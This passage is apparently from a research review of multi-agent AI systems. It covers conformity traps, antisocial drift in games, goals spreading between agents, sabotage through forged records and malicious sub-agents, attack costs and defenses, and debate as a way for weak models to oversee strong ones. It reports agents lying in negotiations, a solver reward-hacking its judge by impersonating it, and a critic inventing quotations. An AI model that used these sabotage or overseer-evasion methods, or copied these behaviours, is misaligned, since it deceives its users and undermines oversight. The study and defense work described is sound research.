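Here $\beta$ is the strength of the majority's pull and $h$ is the model's own bias toward A. Suppose $\beta = 2$ and $h = 0.2$. An agent chooses A 69% of the time when the others are evenly split, but 6% of the time when 95% of the others choose B. A group that starts evenly split will settle on A, but a group that starts with nearly everyone on B stays at about 94% B, even though each agent is biased toward A.

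The trap exists when $\beta$ is above 1 and the bias $h$ is too weak to overcome the majority. For $\beta = 2$, the cutoff is a bias of about 0.27, so a model with $h = 0.3$ would always return to A. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met the conditions for the trap with the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. For example, Gemma always returned to favoring renewable energy over fossil fuels, but in a dispute about gender identity it could get stuck on the side it normally rejected.

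This also explains why a bad position can outlast the agents that caused it. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to 50 ordinary ones, then later removed them. On the gender question, the ordinary agents switched sides and did not switch back after the removal, because by then most of the agents around them had switched too. On energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The 35 agents made up 41% of the combined population, which is not a small minority. De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than 10% was enough in some cases, but these were pairs deep inside the trap.

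Stronger conformity can make a population harder to tip, whether its current position is good or bad. In the example above, the group abandons A when there are about 0.40 stubborn agents for each ordinary one. Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 3 increases this to about 0.56. De Marzo and colleagues found that more advanced models follow the majority more closely, which is consistent with the higher assertion strength of larger models in the naming game. Hussain and Nielbo found the opposite on factual questions, where more accurate models gave up fewer correct answers when a unanimous group disagreed. The most likely explanation is that knowledge helps a model resist the majority only when the question has a correct answer.

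De Marzo and colleagues use "misalignment" for any position opposite to the one the group would reach from an even split, whether or not that position is harmful. Many of their pairs are political disputes, and a few are matters of taste. Their prompt also gave agents unusually little information, only other agents' opinions, and the two commercial models ran with little or no reasoning. In single exchanges, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen lost most of its resistance when it couldn't see its own earlier answer, so agents that keep notes may be much harder to trap.

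Frontier models still defer to a false consensus in richer settings. In Anthropic's test where the shared facts favor the wrong option, groups of four agents, none of them hostile or committed to a position, discussed the choice and then voted. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, but groups of Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time, and groups of the other Claude models did so only 17% to 36% of the time.

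### Conduct that changes with the company

Repeated contact might change a model's general behavior, not just its answer to one question. Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* with three-player games such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. In each of five rounds, the players chatted and then chose whether to cooperate. Before and after each game, the player with a default prompt answered a yes/no questionnaire about its attitudes.

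In some games, all three players had the default prompt. In others, the default player faced one opponent prompted to value cooperation and another prompted to win by any means, including lying. The table shows the average rise, in percentage points, in the default player's scores on four antisocial traits, such as Machiavellianism and the belief that ends justify means. The last two columns cover games with the mixed opponents.

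| Model | Default opponents | Mixed opponents | Mixed, system prompt repeated | Mixed, prompt and trait statements repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +11 | +35 | +42 | +10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +23 | +34 | −3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | −8 | −7 | +9 | −16 |

Llama and DeepSeek became more antisocial even without a malicious opponent, so the competition itself accounts for part of the change. Mixed opponents added 24 points for Llama and 9 for DeepSeek. The other two models barely reacted to the change of opponents, so contagion occurs in some models but not in all.

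Repeating the system prompt before every turn made things worse for three of the four models. Chang and colleagues suggest that a system prompt leaves out much of a model's usual character, such as its agreeableness. A simpler explanation is that the default prompt begins by describing the model as a competitive game player, so repeating it every turn may just make the model more competitive. Repeating an instruction to be honest might have had the opposite effect.

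It helped to add statements that the model had agreed with before the game, such as "It is important to treat other people with kindness and respect." However, these statements came from the same collection as the questionnaire, so some of the improvement may come from giving the model the answers. The questionnaire also measures a model's self-descriptions, which may differ from how it plays. In the examples the study describes, all three players ran on the same model, so the study doesn't show whether a smaller model could corrupt a larger one.

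Selfish behavior can spread without any contact between the agents. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three inexpensive models write selfish and cooperative strategies as plain computer programs, which then played games about shared resources. In a simulated population of 512 users, each user could copy the model and attitude of others who earned more. When the games involved large groups, selfish strategies earned more than cooperative ones, so they took over and left everyone worse off.

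### Goals that pass from agent to agent

A committed agent has to keep talking to everyone it wants to influence, but it could reach many more agents if those it persuaded went on to persuade others. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether goals can spread this way among six agents working on a shared coding project. One agent was instructed to promote a cause and could only send messages to the others. The causes ranged from the welfare of whales to the supremacy of AI over humans. The researchers had used an automated search to find instructions that spread well, so their results show what optimized messages can do rather than what happens by accident. They counted another agent as converted only if its memory file clearly advocated the cause.

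The harmless causes spread among nearly all the models. In one team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, members dropped their coding tasks and began planning software to translate whale calls. AI supremacy spread among Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 agents, but not among Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 or Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. More capable models tended to be more resistant, but the small Haiku also resisted, so training probably matters as well as capability. Even in the Gemini teams, seriously harmful actions were rare.

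Conversions fell sharply when the first agent could message only one colleague, who had to pass the cause on to the rest. In the fully connected teams, most of the conversions had come directly from the first agent. The spread therefore looks more like ordinary persuasion by one persistent agent than like an epidemic.

To study longer routes, Papadopoulos and colleagues had agents meet in pairs, then erased everything except the files each agent had saved. If a meeting passes the message on with probability $p$, the message spreads exponentially once each agent meets more than $1/p$ others, which is five if $p$ is 0.2. Some messages spread for as many as ten hops, but their content often changed along the way. One began as a claim about America's dominance and ended as a note about dependence on a common type of processor and operating system. Its infection rate hadn't dropped, but it no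 longer promoted what its author wanted. By the definition of steering used here, the later agents weren't steered, because their behavior had changed in a way nobody chose. Some messages did keep their meaning over many hops, mostly by having agents copy parts of the text word for word.

Each team appears to have run on a single model, so this experiment also doesn't show whether a small model could start such a chain among larger ones. Adding a short warning about self-propagating ideas to the agents' system prompts made them almost completely immune.

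## Sabotage by a small agent: cost, reach and defenses

In most of these experiments, a researcher prompted an agent to be hostile and put it in the group. A real saboteur coming from outside would first have to add one cheap agent to a system of more capable ones, or compromise one already there. The saboteur may want a particular result, which would be steering, or may only want the system to fail, which is easier.

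### Ways in

On an open marketplace, agents with different owners find each other and share work. An attacker there fully controls its own agent and can change the agent's instructions at any time, but other participants have little reason to trust that agent. A third-party component, such as a ready-made adviser or reviewer, starts with more trust because the operator who installs it also tells the larger model to use it. With a poisoned fine-tune, the attacker tampers with the training data or weights of a small model that the operator then runs. The operator writes the prompt and can read every message, so the attacker has to build in the behavior beforehand and can't adapt it later.

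An attacker can also put a false document where the weakest agent will read it, which requires no access to any model. The most direct evidence on a weak agent working under a strong one comes from this kind of attack.

### A weak reader under a strong model

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested two coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which a main model can hand a search to a cheaper sub-agent. The main model had to answer 180 two-option questions about fictional people from a folder of records, some of them forged. Each forgery could be recognized by its date, which was earlier than that of the record it supposedly corrected, and by its lack of a reference line that every genuine record had. Claude Code used Opus 5 as the main model and Haiku 4.5 as the sub-agent, and Codex used GPT-5.6 Sol and the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra. The table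 shows the number of wrong answers out of 180, with dashes for combinations that the researchers did not run.

| Product and forgery | Main model reads | Sub-agent alone | Main model delegates to it | Main model delegates to an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
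| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, five documents | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |

Delegating to an equally strong model caused almost no errors, so the weakness of the reading model matters more than the delegation itself. Wang and Mannby's conclusion that a system is only as safe as its weakest agent is too strong for some of these results. With the five documents, the Claude Code system made little more than half as many errors as Haiku did alone. In Codex, the main model accepted the correction notice as genuine almost every time, even with no weaker model involved. When the researchers removed both giveaways from that notice, Opus 5 accepted it 175 times and GPT-5.6 Sol all 180 times. A weak reading model therefore adds risk mainly when a careful one would have caught the forgery.

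The sub-agent's omissions are part of the problem. When Opus 5 read the five documents itself, it mentioned the missing reference line in all 180 runs. Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96. The system went wrong in 21 of those 96 runs, and in 54 of the 84 where the report left it out. But with the archivist's note, leaving it out didn't predict errors, so omission can't be the whole explanation. The researchers had also removed Opus 5's file tools to force it to delegate. In normal use, it could have opened the files itself.

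The forger, not Haiku, was steering the result here. A sub-agent built for sabotage could deliberately leave out the giveaways and might do more damage.

A small agent's position as a sub-agent would help it mislead a larger model. When Wang and Mannby gave larger models the same false report, the models adopted it in 102 of 120 cases when it came as a sub-agent's result, but in only 18 of 39 when it came as a message from a peer. Across 18 models, those that more readily believed a forged document tended to be less likely to believe a peer's bare assertion (a correlation of −0.76). GPT-5.6 Sol always accepted the document and never accepted the assertion. A small agent may therefore influence a very strong model more by supplying information than by arguing.

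The error can also spread to other models. In another test, an attacker misled a worker model, which then wrote a report for an aggregator, a model that combines other agents' results. Five aggregators, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, repeated the error in 751 of the 757 cases where the worker had accepted it. The aggregators had no other information, so we can infer little about their judgment from this result.

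### One bad member among equals

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Among Us*, compared many more kinds of system, but without a difference in size. Their group had five versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, each fine-tuned for a different subject. They added a sixth version of the same model and made it malicious in one of four ways:

- a prompt telling it to be deceitful and sometimes answer wrongly
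- *activation steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal signals as it runs
- supervised fine-tuning on wrong or unsafe answers
- GRPO with the reward reversed, so that bad answers scored well

They tried it in eight collaboration methods. Two are *routers*, which choose one model to answer each question. Two have the models exchange text, as a debate or as feedback. Two combine the models' scores for each possible next token, and two merge the models' weights into one model. The prompt and activation steering don't work with the four methods that combine scores or merge weights. The table shows the change in the average score on ten tests, in percentage points, with each test weighted equally.

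| Method | Score without the bad member | Prompt | Activation steering | Fine-tuning | Reversed GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model router | 60.7 | +0.1 | −11.4 | −5.3 | −8.5 |
| Graph router | 54.5 | −1.8 | −18.1 | −7.8 | −6.6 |
| Debate | 57.8 | −1.5 | −1.8 | −3.6 | −1.1 |
| Feedback | 46.3 | −0.7 | −1.5 | −3.3 | +5.2 |
| Averaging token scores | 48.7 | – | – | +1.4 | +1.3 |
| Contrasting best and worst token scores | 43.8 | – | – | −1.6 | −3.2 |
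| Greedy soup (selective merging) | 54.7 | – | – | 0.0 | +0.8 |
| DARE-TIES (merging) | 61.1 | – | – | −1.4 | −2.9 |

Yang and colleagues report worst-case relative losses of 21.7% for the language-model router and 35.0% for the graph router. Losses calculated from the table are slightly smaller (18.7% and 33.2%), but routers have the largest losses by either calculation.

A router does badly because the answer from whichever model it picks is final. The other models' answers don't change, so this is sabotage without steering. The sabotage also doesn't need to be sophisticated. The model with activation steering scored zero on school mathematics when used alone, which a basic check before admission would have caught.

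Debate is closer to the question here, and one malicious member lowered its average score by less than 4 points. Differences this small deserve little weight, since adding a malicious member to the feedback system apparently improved its score by 5 points. Losses on some individual tests were larger. On CocoNot, which tests whether a model declines requests it should decline, activation steering reduced the debate score from 29.8% to 20.0% and the graph router's from 61.3% to 16.8%. Using five malicious members instead of one cut performance on that test by 88%.

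In debates among five different models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, a bad member created by activation steering lowered accuracy on school mathematics from 73.7% to 54.1%. Two other versions of the bad member, created by malicious training, raised it to 77.9% and 78.9%. Training a model to give bad answers evidently doesn't teach it to persuade other models to accept them. The 4-billion-parameter debater that cut its opponents' accuracy to 25.4% was trained specifically to do that.

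### Redirecting a colleague

A saboteur can also do harm without causing a wrong answer, by getting a capable agent to spend its time on something else. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two AI research agents that worked on related problems and could communicate only through a shared forum. One had hidden instructions to use real findings to draw the other toward a different research direction. A grading model judged whether the second agent had moved substantially in that direction. The share of runs in which it had was 21 percentage points higher with the hidden instructions than when both agents worked in good faith.

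Most of that effect came from frontier senders, but Smith and colleagues also tested some cheaper models as senders. The table shows the increase when the receiver was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Sender | Increase in changes of direction (points) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 |
| o4-mini | 1 |
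| GPT-5.4 mini | 0 |

Three of the four cheaper models had almost no effect. The fourth, Grok 4.1 Fast, did about as well as the larger Grok model and far better than GPT-5.4, so a cheap model can still be influential. None of these models had special training in persuasion, so a small agent with such training could exceed the 21 points. A change of direction may be harmless, since the alternatives were real research ideas.

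In a second test, one assistant (the sender) arranged a meeting with another, each acting for a different person. Each person's preferred time was bad for the other, but another time suited both. All six senders were frontier models or close to it. When told to persuade, senders got their person's preferred time in 36.3% of runs, up from 2.7%, but 34.9% of runs ended without a meeting, up from none. These effects offset each other, so the senders' average result hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the time preferred by the sender's person in 1% of runs, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 62%.

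Senders did much better when they were allowed to lie, getting their preferred time in 69.7% of runs overall and in 53% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which couldn't see the other person's calendar. A saboteur who wants to stop the meeting also gets what they want when the negotiation fails.

### What it would cost

Published figures suggest that a small persuader is cheap to train and test, at about \$600 in total. Han and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model needed about 110 hours of graphics-card time, which would cost \$330 if we assume a rental price of \$3 an hour. Wang and Mannby paid about 28 cents for each trial in which an agent searched the files, so testing an attack 1,000 times would cost \$280.

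Training against the intended target would cost more. In Asawa and colleagues' example, training an adviser takes 32,000 calls to the larger model. If each call were a 28-cent agent task, the total would be about \$9,000.

These estimates leave out failed runs, the search for good training settings, staff time and the cost of keeping the agent running. They also leave out the cost of getting the agent into the target system, avoiding detection, and retraining it when the operator changes models. Most importantly, \$600 is the price of a trained model. None of these training runs attempted an attack on a frontier system, so the figure can't be used as the price of a successful one. The forged records needed no training, so the main obstacle to some attacks is access rather than money.

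### Holding on to a first answer

One defense is to have each model commit to an answer before it reads anyone else's. This does little if the model can still change its answer, as models in an ordinary debate do. In separate tests, Wang and Mannby had 13 models answer from a source, then removed the source and showed them a peer's contradictory claim. Claude Haiku 4.5 switched to the wrong answer on 133 of 180 facts, while GPT-5.5 never did.

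A binding commitment is a much stronger defense. If the three models facing the trained 4-billion-parameter debater had cast binding votes before reading its messages, it would have had one vote in four and no other influence. But binding votes also rule out any corrections that discussion might have produced, such as those from an honest outsider that gained the 70-billion-parameter Llamas 27 points. Copies of one model would lose much less, since Batra and colleagues found that discussion among them barely beat a vote.

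A milder version is to show a model its own earlier reasoning. This protected the 72-billion-parameter Qwen but made little difference to the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Wang and Mannby found that keeping the reasoning protected capable models from a false claim, while weaker models accepted the claim either way. It is therefore a reasonable defense for the larger model in a mixed system. But if the earlier reasoning was wrong, keeping it may also lead the model to reject good corrections.

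Developers can also train models to resist manipulation. Ju, Sun and colleagues restored their receivers' accuracy this way, but such training can severely impair agents on longer tasks. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) used 97 agent tasks to test models trained to resist manipulated content. The defended models ran out of time on 99% of the tasks, compared with 13% for undefended ones. Some refused or produced invalid actions before they had seen any outside content. Straightforward attacks still often succeeded.

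### Limiting what one member can do

One bad member couldn't hurt the systems that gave it little power. Averaging token scores dilutes each model's contribution, and greedy soup adds a model only if the merged result does better on a test. However, both methods start from lower scores. Averaging scored 48.7 without any attack, slightly below the language-model router's score under its worst attack (49.3). Both methods also need access to every model's internals, so an operator can't use them with most commercial models.

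For routers and text exchanges, Yang and colleagues tried removing suspected saboteurs instead. A 7-billion-parameter judge or an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored each member's first output and disabled the lowest scorers. Other versions had the members vote on whom to exclude, or let the router fall back on its second choice. With these defenses, the systems averaged about 95% of their original performance. That average overstates the defenses' effect, because debate kept 94% to 98% of its score on the same tests with no defense. On CocoNot, reversed GRPO had cut the graph router's score from 61.3% to 18.4%, and the defenses restored it only to 46% to 50%.

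Removing a member can also do more harm than the attack. On one programming test, the language-model router's score fell from 89.3% to 83.6% when the bad member was present. Choosing at random between the router's top two models lowered it further, to 72.1%. A rule that always disables the lowest scorer will also exclude honest members when nobody is malicious, and a specialist may look weak on any question outside its subject.

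A saboteur that writes normal-looking messages is harder to find. Some defenses convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and exclude agents whose messages stand out. In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) show that attackers can write messages whose embeddings are close to those of honest messages. The researchers got better results by giving less weight to messages with low token-level confidence, but this requires token probabilities, which an outside agent may not supply.

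Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, point out that most defenses also assume malicious agents act alone. Their defense corrects misleading sentences and leaves the rest of the message unchanged, which should preserve more of what an honest but mistaken agent contributes.

### Checking the evidence

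A model can check a claim against its source without deciding whom to trust, and a sound correction should pass the check. When Wang and Mannby gave their five aggregators the original record, the error rate fell from 96.3% to zero, although the workers were still wrong. In the tests with 13 models, leaving the source visible also eliminated harmful revisions in every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, even when the false claim came from a supposed expert with a citation.

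Sabotage also worked in a real product. Without a defense, delegation led to errors in 15 of 40 runs. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record cut this to 3, having the main model read the record itself cut it to 0, and warning that the files might be unreliable cut it to 1. These results are too close to rank the three defenses. The warning may also make the model reject honest reports, but these runs can't be used to measure how often, because all of them contained a forgery.

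The main drawback of checking is the extra work. Opus 5 used 6.3 rounds of tool calls when it read the five-document store itself and 3.2 when it delegated. An operator who has the expensive model repeat the search loses much of the saving from using a cheap one. Checking also needs a source that the attacker hasn't convincingly forged, as the notices without giveaways showed. It takes the least effort where the work itself provides the evidence. Wang and Mannby's attack didn't work in a code repository, where one search could settle the question.

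## Small models as overseers of larger ones

Small models cost less to run, so operators have a good reason to use them to oversee larger ones. The overseer reads what the larger model does and tries to keep it on task. It can send corrections to the larger model, withhold that model's output, or supply the reward used to train it.

### What the job requires

A small model may be able to oversee a larger one if checking the work takes less ability than doing it. For example, a small model that could never find the two prime factors of a very long number can check a proposed pair by multiplying them with a calculator. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that many researchers have used feedback from small specialized verifiers to improve a strong language model in some respect. For other tasks, checking is no easier. Spotting a hidden flaw in an experiment's design may take as much skill as designing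 the experiment well.

Something also has to act on the overseer's verdict. Sending the verdict to the larger model is enough if that model follows such messages. Software that holds back the output until the overseer approves it is more reliable, because it works regardless of how the larger model responds to the verdict. Much of the research on weak overseers uses the verdict as a training reward, which goes beyond steering through messages because it changes the larger model's weights.

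Finally, the overseer has to read text from a more capable model without being misled by it. Small models often change their answers after reading arguments much less skillful than that model could write.

### A supervisor that writes notes

In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to supervise an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Such agents suffer from *goal drift*, in which they pursue one step toward the goal instead of the goal itself. In one case, the agent's first search, about a film, identified the actress it needed, but its next three searches were about the same film.

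The supervisor, called a steering agent, is a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters. It sees the question and everything the agent it supervises has done so far. It needs about 30 seconds to write a considered note, which is too slow to do after every action, so it first quickly decides whether to step in.

On this *fast path*, the prompt asks whether the agent's next action will strongly influence the outcome. The software reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word and turns them into a priority:

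$$v = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

This takes about 0.3 seconds. The operator sets a threshold $\tau$, and the chance that the supervisor steps in is

$$p = \frac{v(1-\tau)}{v(1-\tau) + (1-v)\tau}$$

With a threshold of 0.8, the supervisor has a 20% chance of stepping in when the priority is 0.5, a 50% chance at 0.8 and a 69% chance at 0.9. The operator can change how often the supervisor steps in by adjusting the threshold, without retraining the supervisor.

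If the supervisor steps in, the same model takes the *slow path*, reasoning at length before writing a note of one to three sentences. The note might specify the exact search to run next. The agent sees it for only one action, under a heading with an instruction to follow it. The supervisor therefore has the same kind of authority as the trained advisers, but unlike them it can stay silent and reacts to work in progress.

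To train both paths, the software returns to a point in an earlier run and has the supervisor write four different notes. The agent then finishes the task twice after each note and twice with no note. Suppose the average scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 with the four notes and 0.2 without one. The slow path learns through GRPO, with the no-note score included as the fifth score in the group. The group's mean is 0.4, so training makes the first two notes more likely and the last two, which didn't improve the score, less likely.

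The fast path learns to rank moments by how much a note changes the result. If $R_j$ is the average score after note $j$ and $b$ is the score with no note, the priority it should learn is

$$q = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{j=1}^{4}\left|R_j - b\right|$$

which is 0.25 in the example. The formula ignores the direction of the change, so a moment when every note does harm ranks as high as one when every note helps. The slow path's signal has a flaw too. If the notes scored 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 and silence scored 0.6, the mean would be 0.28, and training would reinforce the first note although silence was better.

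Training worked well despite these flaws. The agent, a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, averaged 42.7 out of 100 by itself across seven sets of questions. With about one note per task, the supervisor added 1.84 points before training and 6.66 after. The same 8-billion-parameter model, trained the same way, added about 3.2 points when it planned the search in advance and 2.2 when it reviewed the finished answer. Stepping in as often as possible raised the trained supervisor's gain to 17.11 points.

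Shen and colleagues also had the supervisor oversee a team made up of a planner, two searchers, a verifier and a summarizer. It received only what one role handed to the next, and could pass the work on, attach a note or send it back. When the untrained supervisor intervened at every handoff, the team's score fell by 7.14 points and the number of actions per task rose from 9.2 to 24.1. The trained supervisor raised the score by 5.34 points, with 11.9 actions per task. The gain came from questions that require several facts. On two of the three sets of simple questions, the trained supervisor lowered the score by about 3 points.

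### Whether the supervisor was the weaker model

Shen and colleagues chose the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 to supervise a 7-billion-parameter agent because Qwen3 was stronger. Their main result therefore doesn't show that a weak model can oversee a strong one.

The trained supervisor added 5.92 points to the score of Phi-4, an apparent exception because it has 14 billion parameters. By itself, though, Phi-4 scored only 35.4, well below the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, so it was the weaker searcher despite its size. The supervisor may also have supplied search skill as well as oversight, because it is prompted to name the exact query to run. None of the comparisons tests the 8-billion-parameter model as the searcher, which would help separate the two.

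The agent's mistakes were also easy for an overseer to handle, because the agent wasted effort but was still trying to complete the task and had no hidden aim. An agent with bad intent might ignore the notes or hide the actions that would prompt them.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Frontier models will usually be stronger than a small overseer, so the overseer needs help. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed getting it from another strong model. In their proposal, called *debate*, two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model, decides who is right. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors.

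Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,000 steps, which is too long for the judge to redo. The judge asks both for the value halfway through. If they agree on it, their disagreement began in the second half; otherwise, it began in the first. After about ten such questions, only one step is in dispute, and the judge can check it.

According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), Irving and colleagues showed mathematically that optimal debate before a judge limited to quick computations can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. In practice, debaters don't play optimally, and judges make mistakes even on single steps.

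Khan and colleagues tested debate between language models in 2024, using questions about a story that the judge could not see. The debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that the quotes were real. Judges were more accurate with debate than with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to nine tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but this is a weak comparison because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges did better with debate than alone when they could not see the source text, but on most other tasks debate made little or no difference.

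The researchers also let the consultant choose its own answer, and judges found it equally convincing whether its answer was right or wrong. Rewarding a strong model based on such a judge's verdicts would reinforce its wrong answers as well as its right ones.

### When a critic helps the judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when debate works. A strong model proposed an answer, a copy of it acted as critic, and a weaker model from the same company judged whether the answer was right. The critic was free to agree with the answer, so its role was closer to giving a second opinion than to arguing the opposing side.

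The table gives results from *When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later update that added mathematics. The score is the average of how well the judge recognizes right answers and how well it recognizes wrong ones, and a perfect judge scores 1.

| Judge | Proposer and critic | Task | Judge reads answer only | Proposer also defends it | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
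| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-122B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-122B | Mathematics | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | Mathematics | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
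| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Debate helped the first three judges a great deal on logic and code. For gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B, it was hardly better than reading the answer alone, and it made Qwen3-4B worse on mathematics. The researchers count debate as a success for gpt-oss-20b on mathematics because it beat the version in which the proposer defended its answer. But that defense had misled the judge, and with debate the judge did only as well as when it read the answer alone.

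Elasky and colleagues' first paper proposes two conditions for success: the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. On code without a critic, gpt-oss-20b did some checking of its own in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%. Qwen3-4B also checked less often with a critic. The three judges that benefited from debate still checked in at least 90% of verdicts when a critic was present.

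In every pairing, including those in which debate failed, the strong model was better at judging answers than at producing them, so easier checking was not enough for debate to succeed. A small overseer also needs a critic that points out something the overseer would have missed.

The update makes the judges look less independent. When the critic was wrong, the judges' recall (the share of answers of a given kind that they labeled correctly) fell from 0.88 to 0.47 for Qwen3.5-35B and from 0.90 to 0.56 for gpt-oss-20b. Critics tend to be wrong on harder questions, which explains some of the drop, but the researchers still suspect that the judges mostly rubber-stamped the critic's judgments, despite instructions to check for themselves. If so, the small judge adds little, and the quality of the oversight depends on the strong critic's accuracy and honesty.

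Judging is harder still when the judge can't check the facts. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The judge chose between two statements before and after reading the debate. Human judges improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%.

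All three small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, became less accurate. Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, while the declines for the other two were small enough to be chance. Results for stronger judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which may also be chance. The humans had more room to improve because the researchers chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. But having less room to improve can't explain why Gemma got so much worse.

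Panels of seven judges were no more accurate than panels of three, and forcing copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the seven judges came from five different models. An operator who wants several cheap overseers should therefore use different models, and should probably take a vote instead of requiring them to agree.

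### Training a stronger model on a weak judge's verdicts

A judge that is right most of the time may still be a poor source of reward, because the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Learning to score well without doing the task better is called *reward hacking*. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) measured how well a critic prevents this. They trained a solver, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, on competition mathematics. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout training and could solve 67% of the test problems itself.

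The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor. Without a critic, the solver's accuracy rose and then fell while its reward kept rising. The solver learned to insert remarks impersonating the judge or an opposing critic, and nearly all its solutions contained them by 60% of the way through training.

In the debate version, the same model also learned to play the critic, which earned the share of the votes the solver lost. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which matters more than the extra 2 points because, without an answer key, nobody would know when to stop the other training run at its peak.

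This is the best evidence so far that a weak model can oversee the training of a stronger one, since the solver ended up clearly better than its judge. However, the gap in ability was modest, and the two models are closely related.

The result also depended on a fixed word limit for the critic. In early runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks until it won almost every time. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this. Although the critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, it learned from its reward to attack them anyway. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to 50 words, the critic invented quotations and the judge often accepted them. When the solver was allowed to reply, its accuracy returned almost to the level it had reached with the normal judge and a single critique.

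Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026) approximates such training with less compute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote many solutions to each problem, and the software favored those that a weaker open model rated highest. On programming and formal proofs, stronger selection made the solutions more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic mostly fixed this. On visual puzzles, by contrast, selection raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

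The two studies disagree about whether the critic needs training. In Arcadia Alignment's tests, selecting the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues found that critics not trained alongside the solver helped little or not at all. Arcadia Alignment's tests used only 28 questions and applied much weaker pressure than a full training run. A fixed critic may be good enough until the solver learns its habits.

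### Learning from weak labels

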